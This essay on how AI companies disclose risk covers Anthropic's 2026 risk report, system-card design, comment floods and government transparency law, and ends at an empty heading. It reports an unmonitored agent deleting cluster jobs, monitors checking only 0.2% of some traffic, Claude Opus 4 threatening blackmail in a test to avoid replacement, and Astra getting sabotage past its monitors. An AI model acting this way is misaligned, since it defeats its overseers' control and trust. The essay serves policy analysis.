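Most press coverage of the August risk report led with the higher rating for misalignment, including Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was in Section 4, on chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters were off on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught.

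Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 of them. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

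A cybersecurity specialist picked out different facts from the same document. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that cyberattacks changed Anthropic's assessments more than anything else did, but have no chapter because they aren't a category in Anthropic's policy. The incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all occurred in a type of internal traffic of which Anthropic's monitors checked 0.2%. An appendix that starts on page 76 describes the monitoring. Elsewhere, Anthropic described AI agents that ran on a sensitive computing cluster with their permission checks off and no monitoring. Staff discovered the agents when one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

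Anthropic disclosed all of this, and a shorter report might have left it out. But readers had to know a good deal about biosecurity or computer security to tell which pages mattered.

Anthropic's October filing for its share offering contains a different kind of risk information. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). An earlier version had about 80 pages on risk and 48 on the business, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 pages to risk in a prospectus of similar length.

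Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. This leads to some very general language, such as Anthropic's warning to investors that its safeguards "may fail to operate as intended", which is true of almost any safeguard. In the August report, by contrast, Anthropic named a safeguard that had failed and said how long the failure lasted, so a customer or regulator can ask useful questions about it.

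### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most mandatory disclosure fails. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies explain it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better choice. These conditions are seldom all met. A single document can overwhelm its reader. Even if it doesn't, it competes for attention with all the other disclosures that person receives, so improving one form does little to reduce the total.

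There is good evidence that most people don't read disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 households' visits to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. But a frontier system card depends less on ordinary customers reading it, because everyone can benefit if one specialist reads it and finds a mistake. The legal scholar Ryan Bubb also argued in 2015 that the best design for disclosure was still an open question, so the failure of badly designed forms doesn't show that better ones would fail.

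Wendy Wagner, who led the study of the EPA's 90 air-pollution rules, has shown how excess information can benefit whoever can afford to produce it. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), she argued that American rulemaking has no effective limit on what participants can send to agencies. An agency that overlooks an important comment may lose in court, and a company that fails to raise a point may be unable to raise it later. Companies therefore send everything, and agencies have to work through it. Groups with small budgets drop out because they can't afford the experts they need to follow the argument.

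For Heron, a large customer could submit 2,000 pages on why a stronger filter would damage its business. The safety team would then have less time for the biologist's two pages. The AI company could also overwhelm its critics with test results. A limit on the card's length would help only if comments had a limit too. Commenters could attach technical appendices but would have to state their main point briefly.

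Even professional readers miss things when they have money at stake. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with earlier versions. Most companies repeat the previous text with small edits. Those that made larger changes tended to have worse share returns afterwards, and changes to the section on risks were especially informative about later returns. An investor who bought shares in companies whose reports changed little and bet against those whose reports changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict.

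The share price did not move noticeably when the reports came out. Investors apparently overlooked the changes until later news made them obvious. In one of the paper's examples, the medical-device maker Baxter added warnings about the regulation of its infusion pumps to its annual report in early 2010. Its shares did not fall until that spring, after news of a regulatory crackdown and a recall.

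The size of the trading profit is less certain than investors' inattention. McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 published patterns of this kind and found that returns were 58% lower after publication, partly because investors learn about them. *Lazy Prices* still suggests an easy way to improve AI documents, by showing readers what changed since the previous one.

### Grades on restaurant doors

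The best-known success of simple disclosure is Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display their grade near the entrance, so customers could use it when choosing where to eat. An inspection score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

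Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil used this case in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which examined 18 disclosure policies. They concluded that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make and when the company notices their response. Few people would look up a restaurant's full inspection report, but diners see a C grade and go elsewhere, the restaurant loses money, and the owner cleans the kitchen.

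Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later reanalysed the illness data with better records and did not find support for the 20% fall. A large salmonella outbreak had raised illness in southern California just before the grades began, so admissions were likely to fall anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent effect. In an earlier study of restaurant grading in ten places, Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and that New York's scores were poor predictors of a restaurant's next inspection results.

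A simple grade can therefore change behaviour without measuring safety well. Companies would have a strong incentive to seek an A for "biological risk", and a test with a known pass mark is easy to train for. Los Angeles used government inspectors, whereas Anthropic assigns its own rating of "low". If developers used a grade, an outside body would need to set it, and readers would need the underlying scores to notice when almost everyone was getting an A.

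### When too much comes back

A company that publishes a clear draft may receive more comments than it can read. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. The Pew Research Center found that only 6% were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total.

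New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, meaning they used invented names or the names of people who hadn't agreed. A campaign paid for by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million against it. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 comments that did not come from form letters opposed the repeal, but the FCC went ahead with it.

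Rulemaking isn't a vote, and agencies mostly don't treat it as one. In *Lost in the flood?*, Balla, Beck, Meehan and Prasad found that the EPA was generally less responsive to mass comment campaigns than to other comments. This may be partly reasonable, because a form letter seldom contains a fact the agency can check. But people who sign one may believe the number of signatures matters, and nobody tells them otherwise.

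Duplicate-detection software can sort form letters, but language models can word every comment differently. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used a fairly primitive language model to submit 1,001 comments on an Idaho health-insurance proposal. They made up 55% of the total before he withdrew them. Volunteers who tried to pick out the fake ones did no better than chance.

Heron's company could avoid most of the problem by sorting comments by argument. If 10,000 people, real or not, say that the pathogen questions are too easy, the safety team needs to answer that argument only once. It should check a commenter's identity only when it matters, for example if someone claims to have run the test in a particular laboratory. On questions of values, such as how much risk is acceptable, the company should consult a random sample of citizens instead of counting comments, because a random sample would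 be much harder to fake.

### How well the remedies work

Short summaries are the most obvious remedy, and developers already use them. Google published a 14-page model card for Argon alongside a 217-page safety report. OpenAI put the main findings about Astra in a separate numbered overview that links to the full card, similar to the two-part British transparency records. But readers may ignore even a clear summary. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) rewrote a privacy notice using recommended techniques, including a version like a warning label, and found little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to share. Those readers had no particular reason to care, unlike a hospital deciding whether to patch its computers before a model's launch.

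Change logs should help with the inattention that *Lazy Prices* found, but only if they rank changes by importance. In the log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, an edit that limited a promise about "all future models" of a certain capability to "all future frontier models" comes after a correction of a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic explained that the edit restored the promise's original wording. In the log of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a note about the description of the safeguards comes after American spelling and formatting corrections.

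Automatic comparison can also produce too much information. In *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, recorded 251 modified sentences after one update. Many were changes to spacing, punctuation and page layout. A useful log would start with changes to promises, safeguards and risk findings, show the old and new wording side by side, and list minor edits at the end. It should also separate corrections from new material, such as the appendix OpenAI added to the Astra card on 29 September about "dots", always-on agents that use the model.

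Standard tables make comparison possible if they standardise the tests as well as the layout. Campsie and colleagues condensed the cards they had collected into trading cards, which Free Systems' *Model Cards* displays side by side so that readers can see what each developer left out. But no layout can make scores from different tests comparable. Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google each run every safety test that any of them runs. This would cost more, and developers could train their models to do well on a shared test, so they would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries but doesn't require companies to use the same tests.

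Page limits are easy to enforce but also easy to evade. American environmental impact statements can still have thousands of pages because the limit excludes appendices. A limit on a system card's main text would help if it made the company choose its most important findings, but it would do harm if the company cut its accounts of incidents and kept the ratings, which ai.rud.is described as the least interesting part of Anthropic's report.

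Expert intermediaries probably do the most to reduce information overload at present. Mowshowitz's summary of the August report has 12,346 words, according to a listing of his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and takes about 52 minutes to read at Brysbaert's speed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he welcomed the new information but noted that it meant another 186 pages to read every so often. Much of the public's understanding of these documents depends on a few people being willing to keep reading and summarizing them.

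Intermediaries also make mistakes. SiliconANGLE described two categories of risk in the August report and placed biological weapons in "Threat Model 1", but Anthropic's contents list uses "Autonomy threat model 1" for misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, lists three categories, while ai.rud.is lists four, apparently because it splits chemical and biological weapons into existing and novel types. Someone who read only one summary might not have known to check it.

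Careful review is also slow. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, more than nine weeks after the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had also examined the February report, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options for Anthropic's staff surveys, which a general reader would be unlikely to suggest. But a review that takes nine weeks can't inform a 30-day comment period unless the reviewers start before the draft is public.

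AI can summarize reports much faster than people can, but it can also overstate their findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten language models on almost 5,000 summaries of scientific texts. Some of the leading models stated findings more broadly than the original in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. Newer models have replaced all ten, so current error rates may be lower. Dropping a qualification is a particularly bad error in a risk report, where a summary can turn "we found no evidence of misuse in the transcripts we checked" into "there was no misuse".

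A model may be more useful for finding relevant pages than for summarizing them. The biologist could ask it for every passage on pathogen testing and then read those passages herself. Models can also look for omissions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to check the August draft. The review took 24 minutes and included the criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed the criticisms were fair and published them. But the company had chosen the reviewer, which was one of the models under assessment, and outsiders could not see the internal record.

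### A half-page notice about Model 2

A decision notice would combine several of these remedies. It would cover one decision, use the same headings every time, and cite the pages with the evidence. The example below concerns Anthropic's internal use of Model 2. The test results come from Lü Qian's (吕倩, 2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*. The other details come from The Next Web, ai.rud.is and Anthropic's contents list, except for the last row, which is hypothetical.

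| Decision notice | Internal use of Model 2, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Anthropic's staff may keep using Model 2 to write code, run agents and generate data. Anthropic has no plan to release it. |
| Main evidence | Model 2 scored 62.8% on 449 real problems from Anthropic's research, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. |
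| Missing evidence | Model 2 has not had the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register gains in ability. |
| Risk rating | Catastrophic harm from misalignment: low. In February: very low. |
| Known weaknesses | Monitors check 25% of high-impact actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. They do not cover all staff. An unmonitored agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. |
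| Disagreement | Senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating. |
| Full evidence | Misalignment, from page 17. Monitoring, from page 76. |
| Still open | Which staff may use Model 2, and how much of that use to monitor. Comments close on [date]. Anthropic will reply by [date]. |

Most people could read the notice in about a minute. A security engineer would see the 0.2% at once and know where to look next. The notice leaves out Anthropic's argument that the risk is low, which runs to dozens of pages, so anyone who wants to dispute the rating still needs the full report. The failure of the biological filters would need a separate notice because it involved different models, people and safeguards.

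A company writing such a notice would be tempted to list something harmless under "Known weaknesses". Fixed headings make it harder to leave the row out, and an outside reviewer with access to the full report could write that row instead of the company. As with long comment periods, the company should save notices for major decisions, because readers would soon stop reading them if it issued one for every software update.

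## Protecting candid internal debate

The disagreement row in the notice about Model 2 reports that senior staff differed over whether to raise the risk rating. That probably embarrasses nobody, but if the row named the staff and quoted their messages, they might write more guardedly next time or settle the matter by telephone. Many governments address this problem with a deliberative exemption, which lets public bodies withhold internal advice and drafts to protect candid discussion. AI companies can make the same case for withholding their own drafts, but it doesn't cover everything they might want to keep private.

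### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has two premises:

1. People who expect outsiders to read their words speak and write less frankly.
2. Less frank debate leads to worse decisions.

The conclusion is that drafts and records of debate should stay private.

The US Supreme Court stated the first premise in the 1974 case over President Nixon's Watergate tapes, writing that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances" (quoted in Prat 2005, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*). One member of Heron's safety committee wrote that the patched filter would not last a week. If she had expected the public to read her note, she might have written instead that further robustness testing would be desirable. Her colleagues could then have missed that she thought the filter was about to fail and approved the launch, which is the kind of result the second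 premise describes.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because publication also has benefits. Ralph Striker could correct the EPA's cement test only because the agency eventually released its data. People who expect readers may also prepare more carefully and make better decisions. And a company can often protect frankness without keeping a whole document private, for example by removing names or publishing after the launch. The argument needs a third premise, that privacy prevents more mistakes than outsiders would have caught.

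The first premise is also about what people say, so it gives no direct reason to withhold a test result. Heron's score of 63% would be the same whether or not anyone outside the company saw it.

### Advice and adopted reasons in American law

Access laws generally don't bind private developers, but they are useful here because judges applying them have had to decide, document by document, how much secrecy frank debate requires.

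The US Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to publish some material without waiting for a request, including final opinions in individual cases, any dissents, policies the agency has adopted, and staff manuals that affect the public. Anyone can request other records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The fifth exemption covers internal memos that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Courts apply it to advice and drafts that come before a decision and form part of the discussion about it. Agencies generally still have to release facts that they can separate from the advice.

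In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished advice from the reasons an agency adopts for a decision. The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board decides whether to bring a complaint against an employer or a union. Sears wanted the memos in which his office instructed regional staff. The court ordered the release of memos explaining why the office would not bring a complaint, because that decision ended the case and the memos gave the agency's actual reasons. It let the office withhold memos directing staff to bring a complaint, because the board still had to decide those cases.

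The justices reasoned that frankness matters most before a decision, when advice can still influence it. The public has a strong interest in the reasons an agency acted on and much less in those it considered and dropped. If an agency expressly adopts an internal memo as its explanation, the memo loses its protection. Under the same rule, if Heron's chief executive justified the launch by citing the Safeguards Report, the company would have to publish the report but could keep the note about the filter private.

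Congress narrowed the exemption in 2016. An agency can now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. It can no longer use the deliberative exemption for records at least 25 years old. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit ruled, in a case about FBI agents who posed as journalists, that an agency can't establish foreseeable harm with general remarks about candour. It has to explain specifically why releasing that kind of material would impede its own discussions.

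The Supreme Court was more protective the same year in *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*. The EPA had proposed a rule on the structures that draw cooling water into power stations and factories, which can kill aquatic animals. It had to consult two wildlife agencies about endangered species. In December 2013, staff at both agencies wrote draft opinions concluding that the rule was likely to jeopardise some species. Their superiors didn't approve the drafts and continued the consultation. The EPA changed its proposal, and in 2014 the agencies concluded in a final opinion that the new version would not jeopardise any.

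The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts. The court ruled seven to two that the agencies could withhold them, even though they contained the staff's last conclusions about the earlier version of the rule. The majority held that a draft is final if the agency treats it as its settled view, not just because nothing follows it.

This protects staff who change their minds, but it can also hide evidence that a review worked. Suppose Heron's testers report that the first filter fails, engineers patch it, and the final report finds the filter adequate. Under the Sierra Club ruling, the first report could stay private, and readers would never learn that the first filter had failed or how badly. The company could avoid this by publishing the success rate of the first attacks and withholding the testers' comments on how to respond to them.

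### Open decisions in Europe and Britain

The timing of a request matters more under Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to EU documents. While a decision is open, an institution can refuse to release an internal document if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, tested this rule in 2014 by asking the European Commission for draft impact assessments of possible laws on environmental inspections and access to the courts. The Commission had not yet decided whether to propose either law, and it refused, arguing that early release would expose it to outside pressure and narrow its choices. A lower court accepted that the Commission could presume such harm for every impact assessment until it had adopted a proposal.

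The Court of Justice rejected that presumption in *ClientEarth v Commission* in September 2018. The judges reasoned that citizens can influence legislation only if they can see the options before the Commission chooses among them. The Commission can still refuse a request, but it has to show how releasing the particular document would cause serious harm.

This is close to the argument for publishing Heron's draft card, with its alternatives, before the launch decision. The precedent is imperfect because the court relied on the special openness that EU law requires of lawmaking, which doesn't extend to product launches. ClientEarth also waited more than four years after its requests to win, so a right to early information may be of little use if whoever holds the information can refuse and wait for an appeal.

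British law distinguishes more explicitly between facts and debate. Every public authority must have a publication scheme, a list of the kinds of information it publishes without a request, and must consider the public interest in publishing reasons for its decisions. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets government departments withhold information about the formulation of policy, unless the public interest favours release. Once ministers have made a decision, the exemption no longer covers the statistics that informed it. Even before a decision, officials must give particular weight to releasing the factual background.

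British judges haven't always accepted that disclosure makes officials less candid. In 2007 the Information Tribunal ordered the education department to release minutes of senior officials' meetings about school budgets. It expected civil servants to go on giving frank advice regardless.

These laws differ in how long they protect candid advice. Prat reported in 2005 that more than 30 countries had open-government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while a decision was pending. At the time, Sweden released working papers once officials had implemented the decision, whereas American agencies can withhold theirs for 25 years. If frank advice depended on decades of secrecy, Swedish officials should have been more guarded than American ones, but the laws alone can't show whether they were.

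### What changed at the Federal Reserve

The best evidence on the premises comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. From the 1970s, staff taped its meetings to help them write minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could reasonably expect the same for future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what the same members said once they expected publication.

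Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, tested part of his prediction. They recorded disagreement that members voiced in discussion because formal votes are nearly always unanimous. Members became more reluctant to disagree, both about the current interest rate and about the likely direction of the next change.

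The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's public unity to the chair's unusual power. Members can disagree at length and then vote with the chair whether or not anyone will read the transcript, so the unanimous votes aren't by themselves evidence that publicity silences people.

*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses software that sorts speech by topic to examine what the 19 members serving when the news broke said in meetings. It compares the four years before the news with the four years after, separately for the two main parts of each meeting. In the first part, members describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared notes. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates. The table gives the average change per member.

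| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |
| Predicted agreement with the chairman | Not measured | −1.3% (could be chance) |

Members spoke longer, cited more figures and interrupted one another less, as people do when they read from scripts. In the discussion of interest rates, members asked an average of about 1.0 questions each per meeting, down from 1.4. But the software, which predicted dissent from the topics a member raised, showed no clear change in average agreement.

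Factors other than publicity could explain these averages. Staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. The economy also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones, reasoning that newcomers have more reputation to gain or lose. Editing and economic news should affect both groups about equally.

Newer members changed more than longer-serving ones. In the discussion of interest rates, a newer member cut statements by an additional 34% of the earlier average, and questions by an additional 52%, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. Newer members also kept to a narrower range of topics, and their predicted agreement with Greenspan rose by 3.5%. The agreement result is fragile. It lost statistical significance when the researchers sorted the speech into 70 topics instead of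 40, and they found no significant effect when they used the earlier study's direct record of who had dissented.

Publication improved newer members' preparation. In the discussion of the economy, their use of numbers rose relative to that of experienced colleagues, by 48% of the earlier average, and they raised a wider range of topics. Greenspan and the rest of the committee also became more likely to take up newer members' topics at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Members can also take up a topic because it is safe to discuss, so this measure of influence is an imperfect guide to how useful a contribution was.

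The first premise therefore holds up fairly well for unscripted argument, especially among junior people, and poorly for prepared analysis. The Fed studies don't establish the second premise.

The effect could be larger at Heron's company. The Fed's members knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years, whereas Heron's committee might see its debate in the news within days, while the launch was still undecided. The committee could also move its debate elsewhere more easily, because six executives in one building could settle a launch informally and then say little of substance in the recorded meeting. At the Fed, Greenspan used to visit the other Washington-based governors in their offices before meetings to explain his views. These visits probably don't account for the changes, because Hansen and colleagues found that their main results were stronger when they looked only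 at the regional bank presidents, who were based elsewhere.

The Bank of England has tried to get its interest-rate committee to prepare well without pushing members to conform. The committee argues freely on the first day and reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. Kevin Warsh reviewed the Bank's practices in 2014. According to Hays's *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Ellen Meade, co-author of the first Fed study, expects him to seek more open debate at the Fed too. Heron's committee could copy the two-day format, but it would have to publish the second day's statements within weeks, because after eight years nobody will still be deciding whether to use Heron.

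### When seeing the decision makes it worse

Prat, who also worked on the second Fed study, had earlier built a mathematical model of why publicity might make a capable adviser ignore her own evidence. The model distinguishes between outsiders seeing what the adviser did and seeing how it turned out.

Suppose Heron's company asks a tester whether the patched filter has a serious hole. (The filter is only an illustration, but the probabilities are Prat's.) The filter is equally likely to have a hole or to be sound. The tester is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and nobody, including her, knows which she is. A skilled tester always finds a hole if there is one, but if the filter is sound, her result is a coin toss. An unskilled tester's result is always a coin toss. The tester cares only about seeming skilled.

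If outsiders learn only whether her report was right, her best strategy is to report what she found. A tester of unknown skill finds a real hole three-quarters of the time and correctly clears a sound filter half the time, so the chance that her report is right is

1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8

Now suppose outsiders see the report itself and later learn the truth about the filter. If they assume that she reports honestly, they will put the following probabilities on her being skilled:

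| | The filter has a hole | The filter is sound |
|---|---|---|
| She reported a hole | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| She reported no hole | 0 | 1/2 |

Reporting a hole in the filter never makes her look worse than reporting none, and sometimes makes her look much better, so she should report one even if she found nothing. Once outsiders realise this, they learn nothing from her report about the filter or her skill, and the report is right only half the time.

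In this case, publicity leads testers to raise false alarms. If skilled testers stood out by recognising sound filters, publicity would instead lead testers to give false reassurance. Which error is more likely in an AI company may depend on whether the tester hopes to impress safety researchers or the managers who want to launch.

The harm arises only if one answer is much better evidence of skill than the other. If a skilled tester wrongly flagged a quarter of sound filters instead of half, she could report honestly in public, and outsiders would benefit from seeing her reports.

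Prat also found that revealing a decision is safer when people are likely to learn its consequences, because the fear of being proved wrong keeps the adviser honest. He concluded that officials should not reveal an action before its consequences are visible, which counts against publishing each committee member's vote on Heron a month before launch. Waiting may not help either, since the consequences of a decision about catastrophic risk are hard to observe. If nobody uses Heron to make a weapon in its first year, the committee may have judged well or been lucky. The company could ask members for predictions that someone can check sooner, such as whether outside testers will get past the filter within 30 days.

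However, Prat's model does not include readers who correct the report and improve the decision, as the biologist does by spotting that the pathogen questions are too easy. The adviser in the model is also an individual worried about her reputation, while Heron's company has a product to sell. The model is therefore a reason to keep individuals' positions private before the launch, but a poor reason to withhold the company's evidence.

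### Arguing for safety or reporting the risks

Publication can also affect which evidence a company looks for. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues against safety cases partly for this reason. Someone who writes a safety case for Heron has to argue that Heron is safe. The company probably won't stop if the argument fails, and it will want the published version to make it look good. Redwood Research expects this to distort how researchers think as well as what they write.

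It would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out. The report wouldn't have to state how high the risk is. Someone writing a safety case for Heron would look for tests that the filter passed, while someone writing a risk report would also have to ask the committee member why she thought the filter would fail within a week.

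The main objection is that a developer should have to show that its model is safe, and it can go ahead without doing so if no safety case is required. Evidence will probably be scarce, and companies can hide bad news or avoid looking for it. The public would then hear that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. If the company had to make a safety case and couldn't, that would sound like a reason to stop.

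Redwood Research agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but argues that in practice they will write bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws won't provoke strong action. It also thinks that a focus on safety cases makes employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. It would accept a risk report that includes a safety case and criticism of that case. It also wants developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe.

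This reply depends on a prediction about how people will react to a failed safety case, and there is some evidence against that prediction. When Anthropic failed to show safety in May 2025, it strengthened its safeguards because its policy had specified that action in advance.

But that policy also put pressure on Anthropic to avoid such findings, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Anthropic has since dropped the commitment to pause, and its risk reports now explain why it decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they know of no other frontier company that does this in a structured way. They expected the change to make deployment of unacceptably risky models more likely, but on balance they preferred that the company be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep. Without such a commitment, a company can admit more because an admission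 has fewer consequences for it, though this also limits what readers can do with the admission.

Keeping debate private doesn't help if nobody collects the evidence. If Heron's company never tests whether the model can sabotage its monitors, it has no bad result to publish and no awkward memo to protect. Redwood Research also worries that if an outsider works inside a company to write its risk report, staff may share less with one another for fear that it will end up in the report. Rules about what a company must investigate would help more than secrecy. A minimum list of tests would make gaps visible, and so would requiring companies to register tests in advance, as EU food regulators do. Anthropic voluntarily searched the conversations that its biological filters had missed, which a company more afraid of headlines could have left unread.

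### The reaction to Claude Opus 4

The headlines can be bad even when a company has behaved well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, Anthropic gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a newer system would replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted the model to think about the long-term consequences for its goals, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair. They had designed the scenario so that the model had to choose between accepting its replacement and manipulating someone.

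According to Fortune, headlines said that the model "resorted to blackmail" and would scheme and deceive. People on social media also attacked Anthropic over another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for apparent wrongdoing. Some argued that the results were a reason to distrust both the model and the company. Fortune columnist Sharon Goldman worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less.

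A company that cared mainly about its image might reasonably respond that way, but the reaction to one system card is weak evidence that any did. Goldman's two examples of late or missing documents, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, predate the blackmail headlines, so the headlines can't have caused those lapses. Anthropic went on to publish longer and more critical reports, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra had sometimes got sabotage past its monitors. But a company that quietly dropped an alarming test after watching Anthropic's experience would leave no public trace, so nobody can count any disclosures the headlines prevented.

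The deliberative exemption wouldn't have covered the blackmail test, because the test was a finished result about a model's behaviour and publishing it gave no employee reason to fear having offered frank advice. A better remedy is to put the context where reporters will see it. Anthropic could begin its account of such a test by stating that the company and the engineer are fictional, what choices the model had, and whether anything similar has happened in real use. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Fortune, thinks the people who need this information are a small minority who follow the technology closely. If he's right, a company could write mainly for them, but other people would still see the headlines.

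### Which material the argument protects

The argument applies differently to the outcome of a decision, the evidence, the reasons and the internal debate.

| Material | Likely effect of publication on frankness | Closest rule for governments | What Heron's company could publish before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Small, unless the finding triggers a costly duty | American agencies must publish final opinions and adopted policies | Heron is over the High threshold |
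| Evidence | Small for finished tests, but may discourage new ones | British officials must give particular weight to releasing facts | The 63% score, the test method, and attack results before and after the patch |
| Reasons | Small, because people write them for others to read | *Sears* protects advice but not reasons an agency has adopted | Why the company prefers this filter, and why it rejected a two-month delay |
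| Debate | Largest for unscripted remarks by named people | Deliberative exemptions | A summary of the main disagreements, without names |

Rejected options are the hardest to decide whether to publish, because they are part of the company's reasoning but often begin as someone's tentative suggestion. The company can describe the two-month delay and why it rejected it without revealing who proposed it. It would need to limit publication to options that were serious enough for the committee to consider. If it published every idea from a first meeting, people would stop bringing half-formed ones.

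Even if a summary omits names, colleagues and reporters may guess who on a committee of six doubted the filter. Omitting names could also weaken the incentive to prepare that the Fed study found, because outsiders would not know whom to credit for a careful analysis. If the chief executive's staff write the summary, they can soften "would not last a week" to "some concerns about durability".

The company could deal with that last problem by letting any committee member write a short formal dissent for publication with the draft card. American agencies already publish dissenting opinions in the cases they decide, and an FDA statistician's highly critical review of aducanumab appeared before the advisory committee met. The Fed evidence suggests that publicity might improve such a dissent, because it is a prepared document. The member who doubted the filter could list the attacks she expected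 to succeed, and outside testers could try them before the launch. Her original note, including anything it said about her colleagues, could stay private. Some members would still be too worried about their careers to dissent in public, so the company would also need to send private objections to the board.

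## Information withheld from the public and shared with selected reviewers

Some material would be dangerous to publish even if publishing it made nobody at the company less frank. A reader could learn from Heron's pathogen questions, for example, but the company can still show them to a few outsiders. In tiered disclosure, the public gets a summary, selected reviewers get the details, and a government body may get everything. To sort material into tiers, a company has to know which details would do harm if published, whether that harm would fade with time, and whether publishing only a summary would avoid that harm.

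### Five reasons to withhold

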